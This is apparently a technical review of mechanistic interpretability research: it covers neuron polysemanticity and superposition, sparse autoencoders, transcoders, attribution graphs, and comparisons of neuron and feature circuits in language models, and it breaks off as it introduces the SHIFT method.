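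Neurons in language models also proved hard to interpret. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Only 5,203 of the explanations (1.7 per cent) accounted for more than half of the variance in their neuron's activation. In the same year, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic rated the interpretability of neurons in a one-layer transformer from 0 to 14 in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it represented.

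According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, every serious attempt up to then to interpret neurons in realistic models had found polysemantic ones. The essay acknowledges having no demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, though it considers superposition responsible for a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity researchers see.

However, a neuron without an explanation is not necessarily polysemantic. GPT-4 may have explained it poorly, or it may represent a concept that the researcher doesn't know. A comment on the essay describes a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and studies a direction that tracks entropy. The direction responds both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, so the researcher wrongly concludes that it is polysemantic.

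### A new reading of the old examples

In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the discoverers of the cat-and-car neuron, rejected the original interpretation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the AI company Goodfire, he argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition in InceptionV1. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars have in common, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

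He also withdraws the interpretation of the car circuit. Later layers do not recover the car information from the dog neurons, so he thinks the network was not storing it there. He knows of no other published example of such a circuit.

Cammarata blames the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's last layers on the network's architecture. He retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none.

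He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. This tests superposition more directly, because superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will use the same neuron for unrelated things. He found instead that neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had a separate neuron for each kind. If others can reproduce this result, it will be strong evidence against superposition in this family of image classifiers, though language models have many more concepts to represent.

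Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Many recent models compute a neuron's activation as a product of two numbers:

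$$n = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the input to the MLP layer, and $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's two input weight vectors. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so its output is either positive or close to zero, and the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, $u \cdot x$ determines the sign of the activation. The neuron adds $n$ times a fixed vector $w$ to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions. They can also occur on different inputs and promote different words.

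Counting poles makes the units look cleaner than counting neurons would. A neuron that responded to cats at one pole and tax law at the other would count as two clean poles. If the poles of each neuron were independent, an estimate of 90 per cent for poles would mean that about 81 per cent of neurons had one main function at each pole, and many of those would have two different functions in total. This matters more for copying activations than for setting them to zero. Zeroing the neuron on a prompt about cats removes only the cat signal, but copying in its activation from a prompt about tax law also inserts the tax law signal.

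The estimate also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata notes that it changes with the threshold for ignoring weak activations. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people associated with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata estimates from small samples that, counting only strong activations, the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures is closer to 97 per cent. He considers the exact number unimportant and thinks researchers should ask why certain things share a neuron.

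His answer is a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires new uses from existing ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Knowing this history makes the neuron easier to understand, but overwriting its activation would still affect every use that was active on the prompt.

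### Sparse activations in a mixture-of-experts model

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, supplied the experiments that the essay lacked. They examined whether neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, are sparse, have few functions, and fit short descriptions.

To test sparsity, they ranked the expert neurons in each layer by how strongly they activated on each token. They kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen by the router and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. This raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, by 2.9 per cent.

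This result shows that a small set of strong activations accounts for most of the model's performance on any one token. The set changes from token to token, so a single neuron could still have several meanings. For example, it could be among the strongest 320 on texts about cats and also on texts about cars. The loss is also an average, so a small increase could hide a larger one on a few kinds of text.

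The evidence on what neurons do is more relevant to the case against using them as units. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped similar patterns into what they call modes. A neuron with one mode plays the same part in the computation whenever it matters, even if the texts that activate it look different. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

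Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each. A judge model that read only the description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because even a vague description such as "legal language" rules out most random passages. In a harder test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. Replacing the real activations with the predicted ones where the neuron was strongly active undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from ablation.

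*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several criteria for whether a unit has a single meaning: the inputs that activate it form a coherent set, its behaviour fits a short description, or it plays one causal role in the computation. These are related, but a unit can meet one and fail another. The argument against patching neurons is about causal roles, which the study of modes addresses directly. Cammarata's estimate and the 95 per cent figure are better evidence of which inputs activate a neuron and how easily someone can describe it.

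### Unrelated concepts on the same prompt

In the two-neuron example, both variables affect the same activation on the same prompt. A neuron that responded to cats on some prompts and cars on others, but never to both at once, would be polysemantic, but each activation would reflect only one variable. To show that ablating a neuron mixes effects, researchers therefore need evidence about what the neuron contributes on individual prompts.

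Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked for neurons that contribute two unrelated concepts at once by examining what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. They found this in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. If this holds generally, ablating a neuron on one prompt will seldom remove two unrelated concepts, even if many different concepts activate it on other prompts.

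One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows how the two approaches can differ. It is active on prompts about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", but an automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention that word.

Copying activations between prompts can mislead even if neurons never combine concepts. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on both a prompt about cats and a prompt about cars. Patching it from one run into the other changes nothing, so the experimenter would conclude that it affects neither output, as with neuron 1 in the example. Zeroing the neuron on each prompt separately would reveal its effect.

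Neurons that are individually interpretable may also have to be changed together. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, even though those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Patching neurons one at a time might therefore produce only small effects.

### Larger models need more neurons per token

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single model. The research account inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). For each model, it measured the share of neurons that had to be kept on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent.

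In all four families of dense models (models without experts), this share fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number they needed increased:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
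| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A complete account of one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would therefore involve nearly 300,000 neurons, even if each one were fully interpretable. Part of the increase may come from how the study defines the limit. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9 per cent rise is smaller in absolute terms and makes the test stricter.

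inneratom-ai also questions the figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting its neurons, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons under their rule instead of 7.8. When the study ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent to stay within the same limit.

The router may explain some of the apparent selectivity of neurons in mixture-of-experts models. It sends each expert only certain tokens, so the expert's neurons have fewer kinds of input to respond to. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the effect came from sorting the tokens. The study did not include this check for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less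 on which token it is.

These measurements do not contradict Cammarata's estimate that 90 per cent of poles have one main job, because a model can use many neurons that each have one job. inneratom-ai plans to test the estimate by labelling neurons in a separate study.

### Other objections

Cammarata's essay attracted wide attention. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* summarises several criticisms of it collected by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the picture of interpretability.

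Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. His figure describes how much researchers have explained so far, so most neurons could still be readable. Labelling a neuron does not explain how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata said that his findings were not a full solution and left open how much combinations of neurons matter.

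The choice of texts could also affect the results, because a neuron that has one function on ordinary text could have others on unusual text. The LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that an explanation is most useful if it predicts what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. It suggests repeating Goodfire's tests on random strings of words, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and prompts with an invented pattern that the model has to learn as it reads.

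### Superposition in the residual stream

Superposition may occur in some parts of a transformer and not in others. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models close to full capacity.

The residual stream has a much greater need for compression. In GPT-2 XL, all 48 layers, with 6,400 neurons each, write to the same 1,600 dimensions. Linsefors also argues that if superposition were everywhere, interference between overlapping features would create too much noise, and the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Further evidence comes from VPD, a method that breaks a model's weights into simpler parts. It found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons, whereas superposition among neurons should produce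 more.

Not everyone accepts that neurons escape the problem. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe neurons as polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features in ways that depend on the context. They add that the residual stream would cause difficulties even for perfect features. When one unit writes to the stream and a later unit reads from it, the strength of their connection depends on how far the two directions overlap:

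$$\text{connection}(u, v) = r_v \cdot w_u$$

Here $w_u$ is the direction unit $u$ writes and $r_v$ is the direction unit $v$ reads. Because many directions share few dimensions, some pairs overlap even though their connection is useless or harms the model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections joined features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

If Linsefors is right, researchers can intervene on single neurons without first decomposing them, but the original argument still holds for the residual stream, where causal tracing usually restores activations. Encouragingly for work on single neurons, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

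### Training models with sparse weights

Another response is to train models whose neurons are easier to separate from the start. In 2025, a group at OpenAI led by Leo Gao trained small transformers on computer code while forcing nearly all their weights to zero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which made it harder to spread a concept over many neurons. For simple tasks, such as closing a string with the matching quotation mark, the circuits were much smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss, and the researchers could follow them by hand.

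These models take far more computation to train than equally capable ordinary models, and the group had difficulty making them larger while keeping them interpretable. A sparse model may also use a different circuit from an ordinary model for the same task.

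## Features and how they are intervened on

If the residual stream holds many variables in overlapping directions, an experimenter who wants to change one of them first has to find its direction.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

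The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes how strongly each feature is active:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $e_i$ is a learned vector that picks up feature $i$, and $b_i$ is a learned constant. If the match between $x$ and $e_i$ is too weak, ReLU sets the strength to zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction $d_i$ by its strength and adds up the results, together with a constant vector $b$:

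$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|\Big]$$

The first term penalises the difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalises active features, which keeps most of them at zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Without the second term, training would barely favour one dictionary over another, because a dictionary with far more entries than dimensions can reconstruct the same activation in infinitely many ways. The factor $\|d_i\|$, the length of the direction, prevents training from lowering the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. The factor drops out if every direction has length 1, as in the rest of this section.

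Each autoencoder trained on Sonnet's activations used fewer than 300 features per token on average and explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in those activations. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. One of Sonnet's features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

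### Changing one feature

The reconstruction is never perfect, so the full activation is

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error term, the part that the dictionary fails to rebuild. To intervene on a feature, researchers change its strength, keep everything else in this sum and pass the new activation to the rest of the model.

Suppose the activation is (3, 1), and the dictionary has two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and strengths 2 and 0.5. If $b$ is zero, the reconstruction is (2, 0.5) and the error is (1, 0.5). The table shows four ways to change feature 1:

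| Intervention | New activation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Set the feature to zero | $x - f_i d_i$ | (1, 1) |
| Clamp it to a value $v$ | $x + (v - f_i)\,d_i$ | (6, 1) for $v = 5$ |
| Swap in its strength $f_i'$ from another prompt | $x + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$ | (1.5, 1) for $f_i' = 0.5$ |
| Add its direction $\alpha$ times | $x + \alpha\, d_i$ | (5, 1) for $\alpha = 2$ |

All four interventions move the activation along a single direction. With the first three, the size of the move depends on how active the feature already was, so the experimenter has to run the encoder on each token. The fourth, adding the direction, moves every activation by the same amount.

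Swapping is the feature version of activation patching. Swapping the strengths of all the features, along with the error term, would amount to an ordinary patch of the whole activation. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, swap strengths between prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", which call for different verb forms. When they have only one prompt, they set features to zero instead. Zero is a more natural replacement for a feature than for an attention head, since most features are inactive on any given token. Zeroing a feature can still produce an unusual activation if the feature normally occurs with others that remain active.

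How strongly a feature activates is a poor guide to how much it affects the model's output. Templeton and colleagues used a prompt whose answer is the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and measured how much zeroing each feature lowered the probability Sonnet assigned to "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". A feature for the Los Angeles Lakers had one of the five largest effects but was the 70th most active. Across this prompt and one other, a feature's effect had a correlation of 0.12 with its activation and 0.81 with a gradient estimate of the effect. They call the Bryant prompt somewhat cherry-picked, because the features with large effects were less revealing on some other prompts.

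Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features to values outside their normal range to get interesting results. They suspect that moderate values do too little because related features, which normally become active together, stay unchanged. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the highest strength they had observed in the training data. Negative values never occur in normal use, since the encoder's outputs are zero or above. At 100 times the maximum, the model tended to break down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely.

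### Why researchers keep the error term

Researchers leave the error term fixed so that the intervention changes only the chosen feature. In the example, replacing the activation with its reconstruction would move it from (3, 1) to (2, 0.5) before they changed any feature, and that alone might change the output. If they keep the error term, a run in which they change no features is identical to the original run.

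An autoencoder's reconstruction error is often too large to ignore. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small open model, and found that the errors accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model's performance.

However, if the error is kept, zeroing a feature may not remove everything in its direction. Setting feature 1 to zero gives (1, 1), because the error still contains 1 of the original 3 in the first coordinate. A later layer that reads this coordinate still receives that part of the signal. Dropping the error gives (0, 0.5), which clears the first coordinate but also halves the second, which the experimenter wanted to leave unchanged.

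The sparsity penalty can itself leave part of a feature in the error. Suppose an activation consists of one feature with a true strength of $s$, and the autoencoder already has exactly the right direction. Training then minimises $(s - f)^2 + \lambda f$, and the best strength is

$$f = s - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

as long as this is positive. With $s = 3$ and $\lambda = 2$, the feature gets a strength of 2, and the missing 1 goes into the error, as in the first coordinate of the example. Researchers call this shrinkage, and have developed other penalties and activation functions to reduce it.

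A small effect after zeroing a feature can therefore mean that the feature matters little or that the error still supplies the same information. Marks and colleagues handle this by treating each error term as a separate unit that they can also ablate. Ablating an error term measures how much a behaviour depends on it, but doesn't show what information it contains.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not how a layer computed it. The path from a feature before an MLP layer to a feature after it runs through many neurons, and its strength changes with the prompt. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid this problem by training a network to imitate the layer:

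$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - TC(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

Here $x$ is the input to the MLP layer and $z$ lists the strengths of the features. The equations are nearly the same as for an autoencoder, but a transcoder is trained to produce the MLP layer's output from $x$ rather than to reconstruct $x$. It is in effect a much wider MLP layer in which few units are active at once. The interventions work as before, except that they change the MLP layer's output, and the error term is $\text{MLP}(x) - TC(x)$.

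When transcoders stand in for the MLP layers, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to a feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is

$$z_i \times (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ writes and $e_j$ is the direction that feature $j$ reads. The first factor depends on the prompt. The second depends only on the weights, so it describes the connection between the two features on every prompt. By contrast, patching on a single prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames would activate it as well.

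The same calculation can identify what a feature responds to without example texts. Dunefsky and colleagues compared one feature's reading direction in GPT-2 small with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The best matches included "kowski", "owsky", "zyk" and "chenko", which suggests that the feature responds to Eastern European surnames. In a blind test on Pythia-410M, they could interpret 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features, so both kinds were about equally interpretable.

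Some of these connections only reflect interference in the residual stream. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) reduce this interference by weighting each connection by how strongly the two features are active together on real text. They warn that the resulting ranking depends heavily on these co-activation statistics.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Several MLP layers in a row may strengthen the same signal. Separate transcoders represent this as a chain of near-identical features, and a researcher who misses one link loses the trail. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

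$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

The vector $a^k$ holds the strengths of the features that read from layer $k$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$. Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations* (2026) notes that an ordinary transcoder is the special case in which features write only to their own layer.

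On the prompt "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", separate transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. A cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in the first layer. On a similar prompt, it reduced the average path length between input and output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

The cross-layer version's simpler picture may be less accurate. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features activating each other in turn. Ameisen and colleagues note that if the original model works in the same way, the cross-layer version leaves out a real part of the computation.

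Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of compute. By one estimate, training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. More groups can train smaller ones. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, trained one for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features contribute to a model's output on one prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues first replace all the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. The resulting "replacement model" gave the same top prediction as their original 18-layer research model on 50 per cent of test prompts. They used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded the easiest ones.

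Since small errors grow from layer to layer, they build a more exact version for each prompt, the local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and normalisation factors.
2. Hold these fixed in the replacement model, so that each head attends to the same tokens with the same weights as before.
3. At each layer and token, add the error term that makes up the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the real MLP layer.

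The local replacement model then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt. With attention and normalisation frozen, the connections between features are also linear. If feature $s$ has strength $a_s$ and connects to feature $t$ with weight $w_{s \to t}$, its contribution is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The contributions to $t$ add up to its total input, which determines whether $t$ becomes active. The weight includes every direct path through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

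The graph's nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the possible next tokens. Error terms have no incoming connections, so influence cannot be traced back past them. Even for a short prompt, a full graph can have millions of connections. Keeping only the most influential nodes usually cuts the graph to a tenth of its size while losing about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

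For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph had two main paths to "basketball". One led from the words "plays" and "sport" through features that promote sports in general, and the other from Jordan's name through features related to basketball.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the local model's exact match to the original is little evidence of the features' quality, because the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder misses. Researchers therefore also measure how much of the graph depends on errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of to error terms. The completeness score is more lenient and counts each important node whose immediate inputs are mostly features. On a prompt about patent examiners, separate transcoders scored 0.37 for replacement and 0.78 for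 completeness, and the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 and 0.80.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) tested what happens when the model changes but the transcoder does not. After a weight edit that changed one fact, the replacement score on prompts about that fact fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only 0.06. Much of the explanation for the new answer had shifted to the error terms.

### Testing a graph on the original model

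Two systems can agree on one prompt and still respond differently to an intervention. Suppose part of a model computes $a^2$ and its replacement computes $3a$. On a prompt where $a = 2$, the outputs are 4 and 6, so an error term of −2 is added to the replacement to make it give 4 as well. If an experimenter sets $a$ to 0 and keeps the error term fixed, the original gives 0 but the replacement gives −2. An attribution graph is therefore a set of hypotheses about the original model, which researchers test by changing features in that model.

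If an experimenter added a cross-layer feature's direction at every layer it writes to, the change at one layer could also alter the next layer's output, and part of the effect would be counted twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the altered MLP outputs for a chosen range of layers in advance, holding those outputs fixed, and letting only the later layers respond. They often multiply a feature's strength by −1 because setting it to zero does not change the output enough.

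Confirming a direct connection between two features is weak evidence that the graph is correct. If feature A contributes directly to feature B, lowering A will almost certainly lower B, because the experiment uses the same directions and frozen attention patterns as the graph. It is more informative to test whether the effect continues from B to a third feature and then to the output. In the Jordan example, suppressing either the sport features or the Jordan features had a large effect on "basketball" but a smaller effect on the other group, as expected if the two groups affect the output through parallel paths.

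Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of ablating the first feature was 0.72. A broader test made the same changes in the original and local replacement models. One layer later, the changes in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. For the case studies, the researchers usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. A positive result in these studies shows that the proposed influence exists, but is weaker evidence of its size in an ordinary run.

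Frozen attention also limits the method. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but it does not show that a head attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". The interventions cannot show this either, because they keep attention frozen too.

Other groups can now run these experiments with the open-source tool *circuit-tracer*, which computes attribution graphs and lets users set features to chosen values. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath present replications and extensions from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

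### Why features might be cleaner units

A dictionary can have far more entries than a layer has neurons or dimensions, so unrelated concepts don't have to share an entry. This helps if models represent concepts as directions and hold them in superposition, the two hypotheses behind Templeton and colleagues' method. Linsefors expects that MLP neurons are not in superposition, in which case a dictionary would have much less to separate there.

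Sparse training should also separate variables that seldom occur together, assuming that the sparsest description matches the variables the model uses. This assumption can fail. Suppose "red" and "square" have perpendicular directions and usually appear together, each with strength 1. Two separate features add 1 + 1 = 2 to the sparsity penalty. A single "red square" feature with strength $\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs the activation equally well and adds only about 1.41. Training may therefore merge two variables that later layers use separately.

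Features have been easier to interpret than neurons in several comparisons. Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features in Sonnet and found the neurons much harder to interpret. An automated test on 100 of each gave the same result. Of the features sampled, 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in earlier layers, so the features were not just copies of neurons. Marks and colleagues found that human raters also judged features more interpretable in Pythia-70M, but their "neurons" were single coordinates of vectors such as an MLP layer's output, not the hidden units inside the layer. Concluding from such ratings that features are better units for interventions assumes that a unit with a clear meaning in the text also has one role in the computation.

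Feature interventions are also expected to be precise, because changing one feature leaves the strengths of all the others unchanged. Their effect on later layers is precise only if the feature directions barely overlap or those layers can filter out the interference. Later layers receive the whole activation, so changing one feature also shifts the values that later layers compute for any features that overlap with it, as in the pentagon example.

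Finally, dictionaries need no labelled examples, so they can reveal variables that nobody thought to look for. This works only if the dictionary is large enough and its training text varied enough to include the variable that matters. When Ameisen and colleagues studied a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term. Neurons avoid both such errors and the extra computation needed to apply a dictionary throughout a model's training, which Arora and colleagues count among the drawbacks of learned features.

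## The same behaviours traced through neurons and through features

If features are cleaner units than neurons, a behaviour should depend on fewer features than neurons, and removing those features should disrupt other behaviours less. Researchers have traced several behaviours through both kinds of unit. An early comparison favoured features by a wide margin, but much of that margin came from how the researchers defined a neuron.

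### Subject–verb agreement

An English verb has to agree in number with its subject, even when another noun stands between them. Marks and colleagues tested Pythia-70M on four sentence patterns:

| Pattern | Prompt | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | "The parents" | are | is |
| Inside a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers" | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers like" | does | do |
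| Across a prepositional phrase | "The secretaries near the cars" | have | has |

The researchers paired each prompt with one in which the verb's subject changed from singular to plural or the reverse, such as "The parent" for "The parents". They used integrated gradients to estimate how far swapping each feature or error term between the two prompts would shift the model's preference between the singular and plural verb forms, and kept the features and error terms whose effects were above a threshold. They then repeated the search with neurons instead of features.

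They scored each circuit's faithfulness by setting every unit outside the circuit to its average value. The scale runs from 0, the score with every unit averaged, to 1, the score of the full model. They also ran the reverse test, averaging only the units in the circuit, which should lower the score to 0.

Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Replacing the values of a few features and error terms with their averages eliminated the performance, but hundreds of neurons had to be replaced to have the same effect.

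These counts understate the size of the feature circuits, because each error term counts as one unit although it is a whole vector. Marks and colleagues found that leaving out the error terms for the attention and MLP layers mattered less than leaving out those for the residual stream. The reverse test is better evidence for features, since removing a few of them was enough to disrupt the behaviour even with every error term left in place.

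Marks and colleagues also interpreted by hand a smaller circuit of 86 units, which handles agreement across a relative clause and reproduces 21 per cent of the model's performance. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the start of the clause. At the end of the clause, attention moves the subject's number to the last word, where further features promote the matching verb forms. The circuit shares over 85 per cent of its features with the one for prepositional phrases, so the model seems to handle the two constructions similarly.

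### Choosing which neurons to compare

In this comparison too, the "neurons" were coordinates of output vectors, not hidden units. Arora and colleagues argue that this put neurons at a disadvantage, because each coordinate of an MLP layer's output mixes contributions from all the layer's hidden units.

Suppose one neuron detects plural subjects and adds (1, 1, 1, 1) to the output when it is active, and a later layer chooses the verb by summing the four coordinates. Swapping the neuron's activation between prompts transfers the whole effect of 4, while swapping one coordinate of the output transfers only 1. An experimenter must therefore swap all four coordinates to match one neuron, and in a large model a neuron's output vector can be spread over thousands of coordinates. A sparse autoencoder can learn (1, 1, 1, 1) as the direction of a single feature, which avoids this problem.

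Arora and colleagues suggest that hidden neurons make better units because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to take on distinct roles. By contrast, one could rotate the coordinates of the output, and adjust the matrices that write and read them to match, with almost no change to the model's behaviour.

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B, a model more than 100 times the size of Pythia-70M, using features from a public set of autoencoders. With integrated gradients, circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates that scored equally well. Feature circuits were still somewhat smaller than hidden-neuron circuits. When the researchers ranked the units with RelP instead, this difference disappeared too, and about 200 neurons gave near-perfect scores on both tests.

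Part of the original gap therefore came from the method used to find the circuits. RelP greatly improved the neuron circuits, slightly improved circuits of features trained on MLP outputs, and did not improve circuits of residual-stream features. A ranking method better suited to features could reopen the gap. RelP could not directly inflate the neurons' scores, though, because it only chose which units to keep, and the tests ran on the original model. The feature circuits could also include error terms, as in the earlier study.

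Hidden neurons also gave small circuits when Arora and colleagues used zero as the comparison value, so the result did not depend on having paired prompts. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, hidden neurons again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than output coordinates did, and performed about as well as features. In Gemma-2-2B, using a dictionary four times as large made little difference to the size of the feature circuits.

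Several of the neurons also had recognisable grammatical roles. For sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", neurons in the middle layers tracked the grammatical number of the first noun, and neurons in the last layers, at the word before the verb, tracked the number of the verb. One neuron in layer 17 responded to plural nouns in several languages, and one in layer 29 was active before forms of "be". Marks and colleagues found a similar division of roles among features in Pythia-70M.

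The neurons' roles were not obvious from their automatically generated descriptions. For example, the description of the plural-noun neuron's positive side begins "words indicating qualities or categories". Arora and colleagues recognised the neuron's role by reading the texts that activated it most strongly.

### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also tested features on a classifier that relied on the wrong information. They trained it to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies, using Pythia-70M's activations averaged over each text. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the right label as well as profession did. When tested on equal numbers of men and women in each profession, the classifier identified the profession correctly 61.9 per cent of the time, and its answers matched the person's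 gender 87.4 per cent of the time.

The usual remedy is to collect data in which gender and profession come apart. Marks and colleagues instead proposed Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), which needs no such data:

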